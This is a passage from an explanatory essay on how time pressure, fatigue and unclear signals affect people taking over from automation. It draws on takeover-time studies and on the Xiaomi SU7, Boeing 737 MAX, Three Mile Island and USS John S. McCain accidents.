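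If underload is the problem, an extra task might help test drivers, but the evidence is mixed. In the 2023 experiment with 180 drivers, a trivia game and a phone conversation relieved fatigue but did not speed up emergency braking. Matthews reports that answering text messages while the automation was driving made people react faster in a later emergency but also raised their distress. He doubts that texting is a practical remedy.

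A more basic objection for test drivers is that the emergency in these experiments came after the driver had taken over. The experiments therefore measured how texting affected her readiness after the takeover, but not what she would miss while reading a message. A test driver has to notice hazards while the automation is still on, as the Tempe crash showed, so any extra task should keep her eyes on the road. Describing the traffic aloud to a colleague might do this better than a quiz, but it would need testing.

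Shift limits help with lack of sleep and long working days, but they do little about a decline that begins within the first half hour. Operators also need breaks or changes of role during the shift. The experiments do not establish exactly how often. Detection fell after ten minutes in the foggy drive, while accuracy in the drone task did not fall over 45 minutes, even with poor advice. In another experiment, 52 people took over after 5, 15, 45 or 60 minutes of automated driving, and performance did not steadily worsen with time. The 15-minute group appeared safest overall, but each group had only about 13 people, so this is weak support for a 15-minute rule. An employer would do better to start with short spells at the wheel, test how quickly its own drivers respond at the end of them, and lengthen the spells only if drivers still respond quickly enough.

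## How time pressure changes the decision

A driver who responds quickly can still run out of time. If she has too little time to act, only an earlier warning, a faster response or a slower car will help. If she has time to act but not to check whether the automation is failing, her best choice depends on how reliable the automation is compared with her own hurried judgment.

### Where the seconds go

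Suppose an automated car travelling at 100 km/h issues a takeover request 7 seconds before it would reach a stationary lorry. Researchers call those 7 seconds the *time budget*. The driver has less time than that to respond, because she must start braking while there is still room to stop. On a dry road, where the car can decelerate at 8 m/s², it needs about 48 metres to stop, so she must brake within 5.3 seconds of the request. On a wet road, where it can decelerate at only 5 m/s², it needs about 77 metres, so she must brake within 4.2 seconds.

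The time required depends partly on what she was doing when the request came. These figures are illustrative.

| Stage | Watching the road | Reading a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the request | 0.4 s | 0.8 s |
| Understands what is wrong | 0.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Decides what to do | 0.5 s | 0.8 s |
| Moves hands and feet, and brakes | 0.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Time required | 2.5 s | 4.8 s |

On the dry road both drivers stop in time, though the one with the phone has only half a second to spare. On the wet road she brakes about 0.6 seconds too late and hits the lorry at roughly 46 km/h.

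The effect of a delay depends on how much time the driver has to spare. If fatigue adds a second to the time required, the outcome doesn't change for the driver who was watching the road, even in the wet, but the driver with the phone now crashes on the dry road too.

In practice the stages of a takeover overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still working out what is wrong. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms to the controls than to perceive and process the takeover request. A louder alarm would do little to shorten the arm movement.

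### Too little time to check

If an operator has no time to check the automation, she should rely on whichever is right more often, the automation or her own quick judgment, assuming both kinds of error do equal harm. Relying more on automation under time pressure can therefore be sensible.

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. People under time pressure depended on the aid more. This improved the joint performance of person and aid when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

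The benefit also depends on the task. In *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Tunstall and Rice (2013) describe earlier research in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while people in a hurry tended to comply and matched or beat it. In their own experiment, time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find. A person who can easily find the target has less to gain from following the aid.

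Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure might stop people from relying too little on good automation. Using time pressure for this purpose would be dangerous, because hurried people also follow bad automation, and an aid's reliability can fall without anyone noticing.

Later experiments on luggage screening did not find the benefit. Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images, alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. When the aid gave its advice before people looked, time pressure harmed performance with or without it. When the advice came after they had looked, time pressure harmed only the people working alone. Perhaps those who looked first had formed their own judgment, which the aid could then correct. Drivers rarely get to look first, because they often look up only in response to the takeover request.

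Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured how much of each luggage image people checked before deciding whether it contained a gun or a knife. The 45 participants uncovered each image piece by piece with a mouse and had either 5 or 10 seconds to decide. For half the images, they had an aid that was right 85% of the time. Participants given 10 seconds were right 90.4% of the time, compared with 83.7% for those given 5 seconds. Those given 5 seconds searched faster but uncovered less of a harmless bag before declaring it safe.

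Participants did not depend on the aid more when they had 5 seconds instead of 10. Rieger and colleagues point out that earlier studies had used much stronger time pressure, and that ignoring this aid was reasonable because people did slightly better without it. The second point is weaker for participants with only 5 seconds. On a measure of sensitivity similar to *d*′, the aid alone scored 2.59, while participants scored 2.81 with 10 seconds and 1.96 with 5, averaged over images with and without the aid. Those with 5 seconds would therefore probably have gained more from following it.

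Time pressure increased misses by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by only 4.0. The difference may partly reflect the experiment's rules, which counted anyone who ran out of time as having judged the bag safe. Many automated systems have a similar default. An autopilot generally stays on unless someone disconnects it, so failing to decide in time has the same effect as choosing to leave it on.

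### How a person can make a good aid worse

Rieger and Manzey (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, asked people to find target letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure made people less sensitive to the targets when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. People with the aid also searched less. However, people using the aid always did worse than the aid alone.

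Rieger and Manzey take the reduced searching as a sign that participants followed the aid without checking it thoroughly. But participants must also have rejected some of its good advice, because if they had always followed the aid, they would have done as well as it did instead of worse.

Suppose the aid is right on 95% of images and a hurried person on 80%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on 23 images in every hundred, with the aid right on 19 of these and the person on 4. If she overrules the aid in a random half of the disagreements, the final decisions will be 87.5% accurate, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the aid would. To beat the aid, she has to be right more than half the times she overrules it. That means distinguishing the 4 images she has right from the 19 she has wrong, which is hard without a longer look.

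However, accuracy counts all errors as equally bad. If missing a weapon is far worse than opening a harmless bag, a screener should sometimes open a bag that the aid has marked as safe, even though it probably is safe. The medical result is harder to justify this way because it concerns sensitivity, not the response criterion.

Designers can make advice quicker to check. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission. They used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds. Greater transparency, which generally means showing people more of the basis for the advice, made them more accurate. It still would not help a driver who has too little time to read the explanation.

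### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation, with 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

| Comparison | Average difference in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, compared with less | 1.35 s slower |
| Using a handheld device, compared with not using one | 1.33 s slower |
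| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing else | 1.19 s slower |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| A takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
| A sound or vibration, compared with a visual request only | 1.41 s faster |

The results for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each. The benefit of a request is also uncertain. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports that alerts reduce take-over time by 64.7%, far more than the 0.58 seconds Zhang and colleagues report.

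Drivers take over from automation more slowly when they have more time. They took 2.25 seconds on average in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. A driver with plenty of time may check her mirrors and adjust her seat first. The overall average of 2.72 seconds therefore does not show how fast drivers can respond.

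The average response time may underestimate how long drivers take to respond in their first real emergency. In most of the studies, each participant drove under several conditions, and practice made people faster. The averages also leave out people who never responded.

Nearly all the studies used simulators. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, compare them with 1,143 takeovers in real cars reported by four manufacturers, which took only 1.14 seconds on average. This does not prove that ordinary drivers are faster on the road, because the manufacturers' records probably came from trained test drivers who were watching for trouble. But people in a simulator know that a crash cannot hurt them, so they may feel less need to hurry.

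Zhang and colleagues think simulators may correctly show what makes drivers take over faster or slower, even if the exact times differ from those on the road. A designer can reasonably conclude that holding a phone slows a takeover, but not that it adds exactly 1.33 seconds on a motorway.

### Quick responses and slow drivers

As with the drivers woken from deep sleep, a prompt takeover is not necessarily a good one. Many studies measure takeover time up to the moment the driver has turned the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way, and a driver can do either before she understands what is in front of her.

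Liang and colleagues list an experiment in which drivers who had 7 seconds to respond did so after 2.89 seconds on average, and those who had 5 seconds did so after 2.10. The drivers with less time responded sooner, but probably looked around less. Zhang and colleagues cite the same experiment among several in which drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but hazardously, with severe braking or steering.

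Fast takeovers are linked to danger partly because drivers respond fastest in emergencies, where a takeover is more likely to end badly however well they drive. Even so, a designer cannot treat a shorter takeover time as an improvement without checking what drivers did next. In the threshold formula, a quicker response reduces *m*₁, the risk of taking over from failing automation, only if it leaves the driver better able to avoid an accident.

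Average takeover times also mislead designers because they hide the slowest drivers. Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but a few take much longer. Suppose the time drivers take to start braking follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail on the slow side, with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds. In the earlier example with the lorry, about 5% of drivers would brake too late on the dry road and about 11% on the wet one, even though the average driver would brake in time on both.

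An average can hide the effect of fatigue. If one driver in a hundred nods off and takes 15 seconds to take over instead of 2.7, the average rises by only about an eighth of a second. That driver will probably crash, but a small experiment that compares averages would almost certainly miss the effect. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results cannot be used to estimate crash risk or set a safe time budget, because accidents may come from such extremes.

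### The Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China, killing three college students (AFP, 2025). The car had been steering itself and controlling its speed through roadworks. CarNewsChina's *First fatal accident involving Xiaomi SU7 claims three lives on Chinese highway* (2025) gives the sequence of events from the company's log.

| Time (pm) | Event |
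|---|---|
| 10:27:17 | The assisted-driving system comes on, at 116 km/h |
| 10:28:17 | The car issues a mild distraction warning |
| 10:36:48 | The car tells the driver to hold the steering wheel |
| 10:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and requests deceleration |
| 10:44:25 | The driver takes over, turns the wheel 22° left and presses the brake pedal 31% |
| 10:44:26 | The wheel is 1° to the right, and the brake pedal is at 38% |
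| 10:44:26–28 | The car hits the barrier |

According to the log, the impact came two to four seconds after the warning. Fortune (2025) and AFP say only that it came seconds later, while KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reports that it came three seconds after the driver took over, at the long end of the range. All these accounts rely on Xiaomi's data, so they do not independently confirm the interval.

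The driver responded in about one second, much faster than the average in the simulator studies, and still hit the barrier at 97 km/h. Full braking on taking over could have stopped the car in time if the impact came four seconds after the warning, but not if it came after two. With four seconds, the driver had roughly 90 metres left on taking over, and a car at 116 km/h needs about 65 metres to stop with hard braking on a dry road. With two seconds, only about 30 metres were left, and full braking would have reduced the speed to about 85 km/h at best.

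The brake pedal readings suggest that the driver did not brake fully at first, though pedal position is not a direct measure of braking force. One second is very little time to identify an obstacle and decide whether to brake or steer around it. The driver understandably did both, and the steering wheel was almost straight again a second later.

A driver who was watching the road might have seen the roadworks early enough to take over before Xiaomi's driver-assistance system gave its warning. Earlier warnings about distraction and holding the wheel, about 16 and 8 minutes before the crash, suggest that the driver was not always ready to take over. They don't show whether the driver was ready just before the crash, or whether the driver was tired.

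The car might also have detected the barrier sooner with better sensors. According to TRT World's *China's Xiaomi SU7 EV crash under investigation as company shares data*, the car was the standard version, which lacks lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Nothing published with the log shows whether lidar would have helped.

### Giving tired drivers more time

Few experiments have combined fatigue with an urgent takeover. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites one by Feldhütter and others, in which drivers had 5 seconds to take over. Fatigued drivers braked harder, chose worse paths, and had a higher crash risk than alert drivers. Their first responses were also more often inappropriate.

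Zhang and colleagues assembled the largest collection of takeover times, but too few studies had recorded drowsiness for them to include it in their main analysis. The collection is therefore of little use for estimating how much longer a tired driver needs to take over.

The obvious remedy is to warn drivers earlier, but researchers disagree about how much earlier. The experiments tabulated in Liang and colleagues' review suggest time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 seconds. If a warning comes too early, a driver who sees nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

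In their 2025 article, Liang and colleagues propose that the car should adjust the time budget to the driver and the situation. The car would predict how long the driver needs to take over, then add a *buffer* of time to steer or brake safely once in control. They base the buffer on a simulator experiment in which 57 drivers each took over nine times, with varying traffic and a memory task of varying difficulty. Drivers always had 7 seconds before they would reach a collision ahead. Nobody crashed, but drivers generally wanted more time.

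Takeovers that left a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds went best, with gentler braking and less perceived risk. But the experimenters did not set the buffer directly. Every driver had 7 seconds, so drivers left that buffer by taking over within 1 to 2 seconds. Drivers who respond that quickly may also be better at steering and braking, so the result does not prove that a slow driver given a longer buffer would drive as well as a fast one.

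The proposed rule adds 6.35 seconds when the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds when it is longer. A driver predicted to need 3.1 seconds would thus get less time (8.40 seconds) than one predicted to need 2.9 (9.25 seconds). A smooth formula would avoid this drop at the 3-second cutoff.

Liang and colleagues found that their rule matched drivers' preferences better than a fixed 7-second budget, with a 13% smaller average error. Their experiments have not yet tested the rule with people driving under it, and drivers' preferences don't measure their safety. The rule also requires the car to detect trouble early enough. At 100 km/h, a 9-second budget requires detecting it 250 metres ahead, which is impossible when another car suddenly cuts in. Liang and colleagues therefore limit their proposal to situations that are not time-critical.

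Tired drivers might benefit most from extra time, but their takeover times are also likely to be the hardest to predict. Liang and colleagues' review describes predictions from heart rate and similar signals as still emerging and vulnerable to noise and movement. Until those predictions improve, a car that detects possible signs of drowsiness could prompt the driver to take over well before the motorway ends, or plan a stop, instead of relying on a precise estimate of takeover time.

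### Pilots who do not expect the failure

Regulators who approve autopilots have to assume how quickly a pilot will respond to a fault. In certification tests, by long-standing convention, a pilot who has recognised an autopilot fault waits three seconds in cruise, or one second on approach, before starting to recover. The delay is shorter on approach because pilots pay closer attention to the controls near the ground. If the aircraft stays within safe limits despite the delay, the autopilot passes that part of the test.

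Timing in these tests starts when the pilot recognises the fault, so the three seconds allow only for deciding and acting. Evaluators have to judge separately how long noticing and understanding the fault will take. The allowance does not help a pilot who is slow to recognise the problem, as on the China Airlines flight in 1985, when 67 seconds passed between the autopilot turning the control wheel as far as it could and the captain disengaging it.

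Startle can make the assumption fail even when the pilot notices the fault at once. Startle is the involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm or a violent lurch. Muscles tense, the heart speeds up, and attention jumps to whatever caused the shock. Surprise often accompanies startle and may last longer, because the pilot has to work out why the aircraft is not doing what she expected. A test pilot who knows a fault is coming avoids much of the startle and surprise.

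In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, drivers in a simulator responded about half a second faster when they could anticipate a takeover request. This is a reason to be wary of reaction times from people who were expecting an event, although it doesn't establish how many seconds regulators should add for pilots.

A startled pilot may take longer than three seconds to respond, or may immediately pull hard on the controls when she should have pushed. Regulators could allow for slow responses by assuming a longer delay, but this would not protect the aircraft from an immediate wrong response. Training can help with both, particularly if the failures come without notice and at different points in the flight. If pilots know that every simulator session includes an engine failure after take-off, they practise the recovery without being surprised.

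Evaluators could test their assumptions by giving ordinary airline pilots unexpected failures, including towards the end of a night duty. They should look at the slowest responses and wrong first actions as well as the average response time. They should also include failures that set off several alerts at once, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, because a pilot may notice every alert within a second and still not know which system to disengage.

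## What operators do when the signs are unclear

A pilot who notices every alert immediately may still be unable to tell whether the automation is failing. Evidence is ambiguous when it fits working and failing automation about equally well. Such evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it barely changes the operator's estimate of *p*, the probability of failure.

Signs can be unclear in three ways. They may conflict, so that one suggests a failure and another suggests normal operation or a different failure. They may agree but point to the wrong fault. Or an operator may not know who or what has control, so a system following someone else's commands looks broken.

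When signs conflict, looking longer can help if the operator finds a new sign. But she does not think she needs to look longer if all the signs she has point to the wrong fault.

### Conflicting signs: the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle (a high *angle of attack*). To counter this, Boeing added MCAS, software that lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor reported too high an angle. The pilots could stop or reverse it with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. If the reported angle was still too high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

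MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off, so disconnecting the autopilot did not disengage it. To stop MCAS, pilots had to move two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's motor. This also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, so they could then move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand.

Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, immediately relieve the force on the controls by retrimming, and, if the movement continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which included the cutout switches. Boeing had pilots test the hazard in a simulator, but simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not the sensor failure that might cause it. The pilots felt the control column get heavier and saw the trim wheel turn, with no other alarms to distract them. On this basis, Boeing rated the hazard "major", two steps below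 "catastrophic".

Three crews later faced the real failure. Each time, a faulty sensor on the captain's side reported an angle of attack that was far too high, and the *stick shaker*, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off. The captain's speed and altitude readings were too low and disagreed with the first officer's. MCAS began to push the nose down only after the flaps came up.

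| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| Crew's response to MCAS | Trimmed against it, then used the cutout switches | Trimmed against it more than 20 times | Trimmed partly against it, used the cutout switches, then restored the power |
| Outcome | Landed | 189 people died | 157 people died |

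The two Lion Air flights used the same aircraft. On the first, the crew countered MCAS several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain moved the switches to cutout, then back to normal, and the trouble returned almost at once. He cut the power again, and the crew flew on, trimming with the hand wheel. Switching the motor back on had tested his diagnosis, and the result was much easier to interpret than the alarms. He could run this test safely because the aircraft was under control. According to Bloomberg (2019), an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had diagnosed the problem and told the crew what to do.

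The next day's crew did not know any of this. Indonesian investigators, whose findings the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, noted that the aircraft's log contained no mention of the continuous stick shaker or the runaway stabiliser checklist. The new crew kept trimming the nose back up. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which would have kept MCAS off, but then retracted them. MCAS activated repeatedly over the next six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few inputs. AirInsight quotes another Indonesian finding, that nothing immediately linked the stabiliser's movement to the runaway procedure, so Boeing should not have relied on pilots to perform that procedure from memory.

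The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses. It recommended that manufacturers account for all possible alerts when they assess how pilots will respond, and that the FAA develop standards for displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action. The recommendations rest on preliminary accident data, but the gap in Boeing's tests is clear whatever caused each crew's response. The alerts made a correct diagnosis harder but not impossible, since the first Lion Air crew worked out the problem despite them.

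### Why Ethiopian 302 crashed after its crew used the switches

The Ethiopian crew had more guidance than the Lion Air crew. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had ordered an expanded runaway stabilizer procedure that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. The crew moved the switches to cutout within about 40 seconds of the first MCAS activation.

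The times below come from the Ethiopian Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022). The stabiliser was at 4.6 units when the autopilot disconnected. A lower number means more nose-down trim.

| Time after MCAS first acted | Event | Stabiliser |
|---|---|---|
| −77 s | The stick shaker starts | |
| −4 s | The autopilot disconnects itself | 4.6 |
| 0–9 s | MCAS lowers the nose | 2.1 |
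| 14 s | The captain trims up for about 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 22 s | MCAS acts again | |
| 28 s | The captain trims up for 9 seconds | 2.3 |
| 38 s | The crew probably move the switches to cutout | 2.3 |
| 43 s | MCAS sends a third command, with no effect | 2.3 |
| 1 min 21 s | The overspeed warning starts | 2.3 |
| 1 min 54 s | The first officer finds that he cannot trim by hand | 2.3 |
| 3 min 11 s | The crew have restored the power to the motor | 2.3 |
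| 3 min 21 s | MCAS acts again | 1.0 |
| 3 min 44 s | The recordings end | |

The third MCAS command had no effect, so the switches had worked. But they left the stabiliser well nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling with an average force of 94 pounds. They could now correct the trim only with the hand wheel, which would have taken about 40 turns. The aircraft was flying at about 340 knots, and pilots in simulator trials could not turn the wheel above 220 knots with the stabiliser that far out of position, as FlightGlobal reports.

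The crew then restored the power, probably because they could find no other way to move the stabiliser. The captain made two brief trim inputs. Five seconds later MCAS acted again, and the aircraft went into its final dive.

The captain would have had a better chance if he had kept trimming before anyone touched the cutout switches. MCAS had moved the stabiliser by about 1.9 units on its second activation, and he had reversed that in about 9 seconds. At the same rate, roughly 11 more seconds would have brought the stabiliser back to 4.6 units. He would then have had five seconds to use the cutout switches before MCAS acted again. The FAA's order mentioned that pilots could relieve the control forces with electric trim before using the switches, but did not require this. A pilot who has just found the cause of the trouble has good reason to switch it off at once.

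BEA, the French investigators who read out the flight recorders, were more critical of the crew. According to AIN (2023), they said the crew used the electric trim too little and the captain failed to reduce thrust when the speed became excessive. Lower thrust could have kept the wheel easier to turn. They also criticized him for not following the stall procedure, which required him to disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, and for insisting on engaging the autopilot instead.

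That last criticism seems fair. MCAS could not act during the 32 seconds the autopilot was on, but the flaps were not yet fully up, so MCAS would have stayed off anyway. Meanwhile, the autopilot used the same false data and lowered the nose to gain speed the aircraft did not need.

The warnings conflicted for more than two minutes. The stick shaker indicated that the aircraft was flying too slowly, while the overspeed warning indicated that it was flying too fast. A pilot would respond to low speed by adding thrust or lowering the nose, and to overspeed by doing the opposite. The captain and first officer named the faulty sensor, the "left alpha vane", only 50 seconds before the end of the flight. By then they had known about the stabiliser problem for more than two minutes, and even a full diagnosis would not have enabled them to turn the trim wheel.

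### Signs that point to the wrong fault: Three Mile Island

The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania disengaged a safety system that was working properly (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979).

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to let steam out, and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed about ten seconds after it opened, but it stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but this meant only that the valve had received the electrical signal to close.

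The system was losing water through the open valve. Two minutes into the accident, the pressure had fallen so far that emergency pumps started automatically, injecting about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had no gauge that showed how much water covered the reactor core, so they went by the level in the *pressuriser*, a tank connected to the cooling system, with water at the bottom and a cushion of steam at the top. Normally, a high level there meant that the system had plenty of water. The operators had learned in training not to let the tank fill completely, because without the steam a surge in pressure could damage the pipes.

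The water level in the pressuriser was rising. Steam was escaping through the stuck valve at the top, while water elsewhere in the system began to boil and the bubbles pushed more water up into the tank, so the pressuriser filled as the rest of the system emptied. About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, an operator shut one down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

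The valve stayed open for more than two hours, until a supervisor who had come in for the next shift suggested closing a second valve behind it. About half of the core melted. The commission concluded that if the operators had left the emergency cooling on during the early stages, the accident would have been relatively insignificant.

Likelihood ratios make the mistake easier to understand. Suppose a rising level has a 90% chance of appearing if the pumps are overfilling the system, but only a 1% chance if there is an ordinary leak in a pipe. An operator who considers only those two explanations should regard the rising level as 90 times as likely under overfilling. But a leak at the top of the pressuriser also makes the level rise 90% of the time, so the reading cannot distinguish it from overfilling. The operators' conclusion was reasonable given the explanations they considered, but they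 were missing this one, and looking at the gauge for longer could not supply it.

The operators did have other evidence. Pressure was falling while the temperature stayed constant, which the commission said should have clearly alerted them to a loss of coolant. The pipe below the relief valve was also hot, but the valve had been leaking for some time before the accident, so a high temperature there seemed normal. More than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, and few helped the operators choose between the explanations.

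At Three Mile Island, an easy way to disengage automation, which designers often treat as a safety feature, let operators stop the one system that was protecting the core. A control that asked for confirmation, or a rule against cutting back the flow until pressure and temperature met stated conditions, might have prevented this. Either would delay operators in the rarer case where the pumps should stop.

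### Doubt about who has control: the USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned across the path of the tanker *Alnic MC* near Singapore, although the destroyer's steering had worked throughout. Ten sailors died in the collision.

According to the US Navy's 2017 report on the collision, the captain noticed at 5:19 a.m. that the helmsman was having trouble steering and controlling the ship's speed at the same time. He ordered the crew to give the speed control to a second sailor at the station beside the helmsman, but they accidentally transferred the steering as well.

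The transfer moved the rudder to the centre. The helmsman had been holding it slightly to the right to stay on course, so the ship began to turn left. He turned his wheel, nothing happened, and he reported that he had lost steering. He could not tell from his seat whether the rudder was broken or his neighbour was controlling it.

The captain sensibly ordered the ship to slow down. But the controls for the two propellers were not linked, and the second sailor at first slowed only the left one. The right propeller stayed at its earlier speed for another 68 seconds and pushed the ship further left. About three minutes after the helmsman's report, sailors at an emergency station in the stern had control of the steering and the propellers were matched again. The ship collided at about 5:24, too soon for this to help.

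The accidental transfer was possible because the computer's assistance had been disengaged earlier, leaving the crew steering in "backup manual" mode. In its 2019 report on the collision, the NTSB found that this mode allowed one station to take the steering without the other's agreement. Switching to it removed a safeguard, though the mode may have seemed safer because it involved less automation.

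The NTSB identified the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. Several of the sailors who handled the steering were temporarily assigned from another ship, the USS *Antietam*, whose controls were significantly different. The board also criticised the crew for not following the emergency procedure for lost steering, which included warning nearby ships.

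The sailors on the bridge had averaged about five hours' sleep in the previous 24 hours, and the NTSB recommended that the Navy adopt the minimum rest standards that apply to merchant crews. It did not name fatigue in its statement of probable cause. That seems reasonable, because a well-rested helmsman who had never learned how steering moved between stations could easily have made the same report. Fatigue might still help explain why nobody on a crowded bridge worked out within three minutes which station had control of the steering.

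### Why wrong diagnoses last

Accidents show that people can misread unclear signs, but not how often they do so or what makes it worse. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Mosier, Sethi and colleagues (2007) asked professional pilots to diagnose problems from cockpit information. Under time pressure, pilots looked at less information and made less accurate diagnoses, and both effects were stronger when some of the information conflicted with the rest. Pilots' confidence in a diagnosis was unrelated to its accuracy, and those who had looked at less information tended to be more confident.

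Any rule that requires operators to act when they feel unsure depends on their confidence. If that confidence is unrelated to their accuracy, the operators who most need the rule may never think it applies to them.

People also seem to be poor at correcting their own diagnoses. In *Some Results on Operator Performance in Emergency Events*, Woods (1984) analysed 99 simulated emergencies handled by 23 experienced nuclear crews. The crews caught about half of their mistakes in carrying out a plan, but none of their mistakes in identifying what was wrong with the plant. Those were discovered only when someone else took a fresh look at the situation. The off-duty pilot on the first Lion Air flight and the supervisor at Three Mile Island fit this pattern, though two cases chosen in hindsight are weak evidence.

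Written procedures are of limited help when the signs are unclear. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) studied 38 cases in which nuclear crews faced a simulated emergency that their procedures did not fully cover. Crews handled the gaps by working out for themselves what was happening in the plant. A checklist is most useful once an operator knows which one she needs. On the 737 MAX, the stick shaker, the disagreeing speeds and the moving stabiliser each led to a different checklist.

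None of these studies compared tired with rested crews. The experiments on sleep loss give some reason to expect tired people to keep a wrong diagnosis for longer, since they respond less to the results of their own choices. If so, a check by someone new to the problem should help most at the end of a night shift, although the fewest people are usually available then.

### What the operators needed to know

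In each accident, the operators lacked one fact that would have changed their decision and had only a poor substitute for it.

| Accident | What the operators needed to know | What they had |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 | The previous crew had stopped the same trouble with the cutout switches | A log that left this out |
| Ethiopian 302 | They should restore the trim before cutting the power, because the wheel might not turn at high speed | A procedure that mentioned trimming first but did not require it |
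| Three Mile Island | The relief valve was open | A light that showed only the signal to close it |
| USS *John S. McCain* | The next station had the steering | A wheel that did nothing, and little training on the console |

A table like this is easy to draw up afterwards, when we know which fact mattered and can ignore the other hundred alarms. BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* lists "inappropriate" crew actions in its one-line summary of the Ethiopian accident, along with the damaged sensor and MCAS. Some of those actions departed from written procedures, but calling them inappropriate does not show that another crew with the same training and alarms would have done better.

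One way to reduce hindsight bias is to find other operators who faced the same signs before anyone knew the outcome. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a reactor of similar design in Ohio. Like the crew at Three Mile Island later, the operators saw the level in the pressuriser rise and cut back the emergency cooling. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, so it suffered no serious damage. Two separate crews made the same mistake, which suggests that the instruments and training led them to it. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had warned colleagues about the danger, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

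Three 737 MAX crews faced much the same failure and responded in three different ways, which doesn't fit well with either the claim that any crew would have crashed or the claim that a competent crew would have coped. Ethiopian 302 is also an imperfect comparison with the Lion Air flights, because its sensor error was much larger and its crew had heard of the problem.

Accident records are also biased because they include operators who cut back emergency cooling that was needed, but leave out most of those who correctly stopped an unneeded pump. Nobody can calculate from four accidents how often operators should trust unclear signs.

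### "When in doubt, disconnect"

Pilots and drivers often hear that they should disconnect the automation when they are in doubt about it. The advice is short enough to remember in an emergency, and a person flying or driving by hand at least knows what commands she is giving the machine. Following it would also have helped the China Airlines captain in 1985, whose autopilot was masking a problem he could have corrected with the rudder.

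The advice depends on the operator knowing what to disconnect. On the 737 MAX, the obvious choice was the autopilot, but disconnecting it was one of the conditions that allowed MCAS to act. The right choice was the electric trim. The order of the steps mattered just as much, because the Ethiopian crew disconnected the electric trim and were left with controls they could barely hold. Useful advice for them would have been to trim the aircraft first, then disconnect the electric trim and leave it disconnected.

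It also assumes that manual control is the safer state. At Three Mile Island it was not, and the threshold formula shows how far wrong the advice can be. Let *p* be the probability that the emergency cooling is running when it should not be. Suppose that cutting it back when the core needs it causes a loss of 1, leaving it on when it is not needed causes an expected loss of 0.02 from possible damage to the pipes, and cutting it back when it is not needed costs nothing. The operator should then cut it back only when

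*p* > 1 / (0.02 − 0 + 1)

which is about 98%. These numbers are illustrative, but any numbers that make a melted core much worse than a damaged pipe give a similar answer. An operator in real doubt should leave the cooling on.

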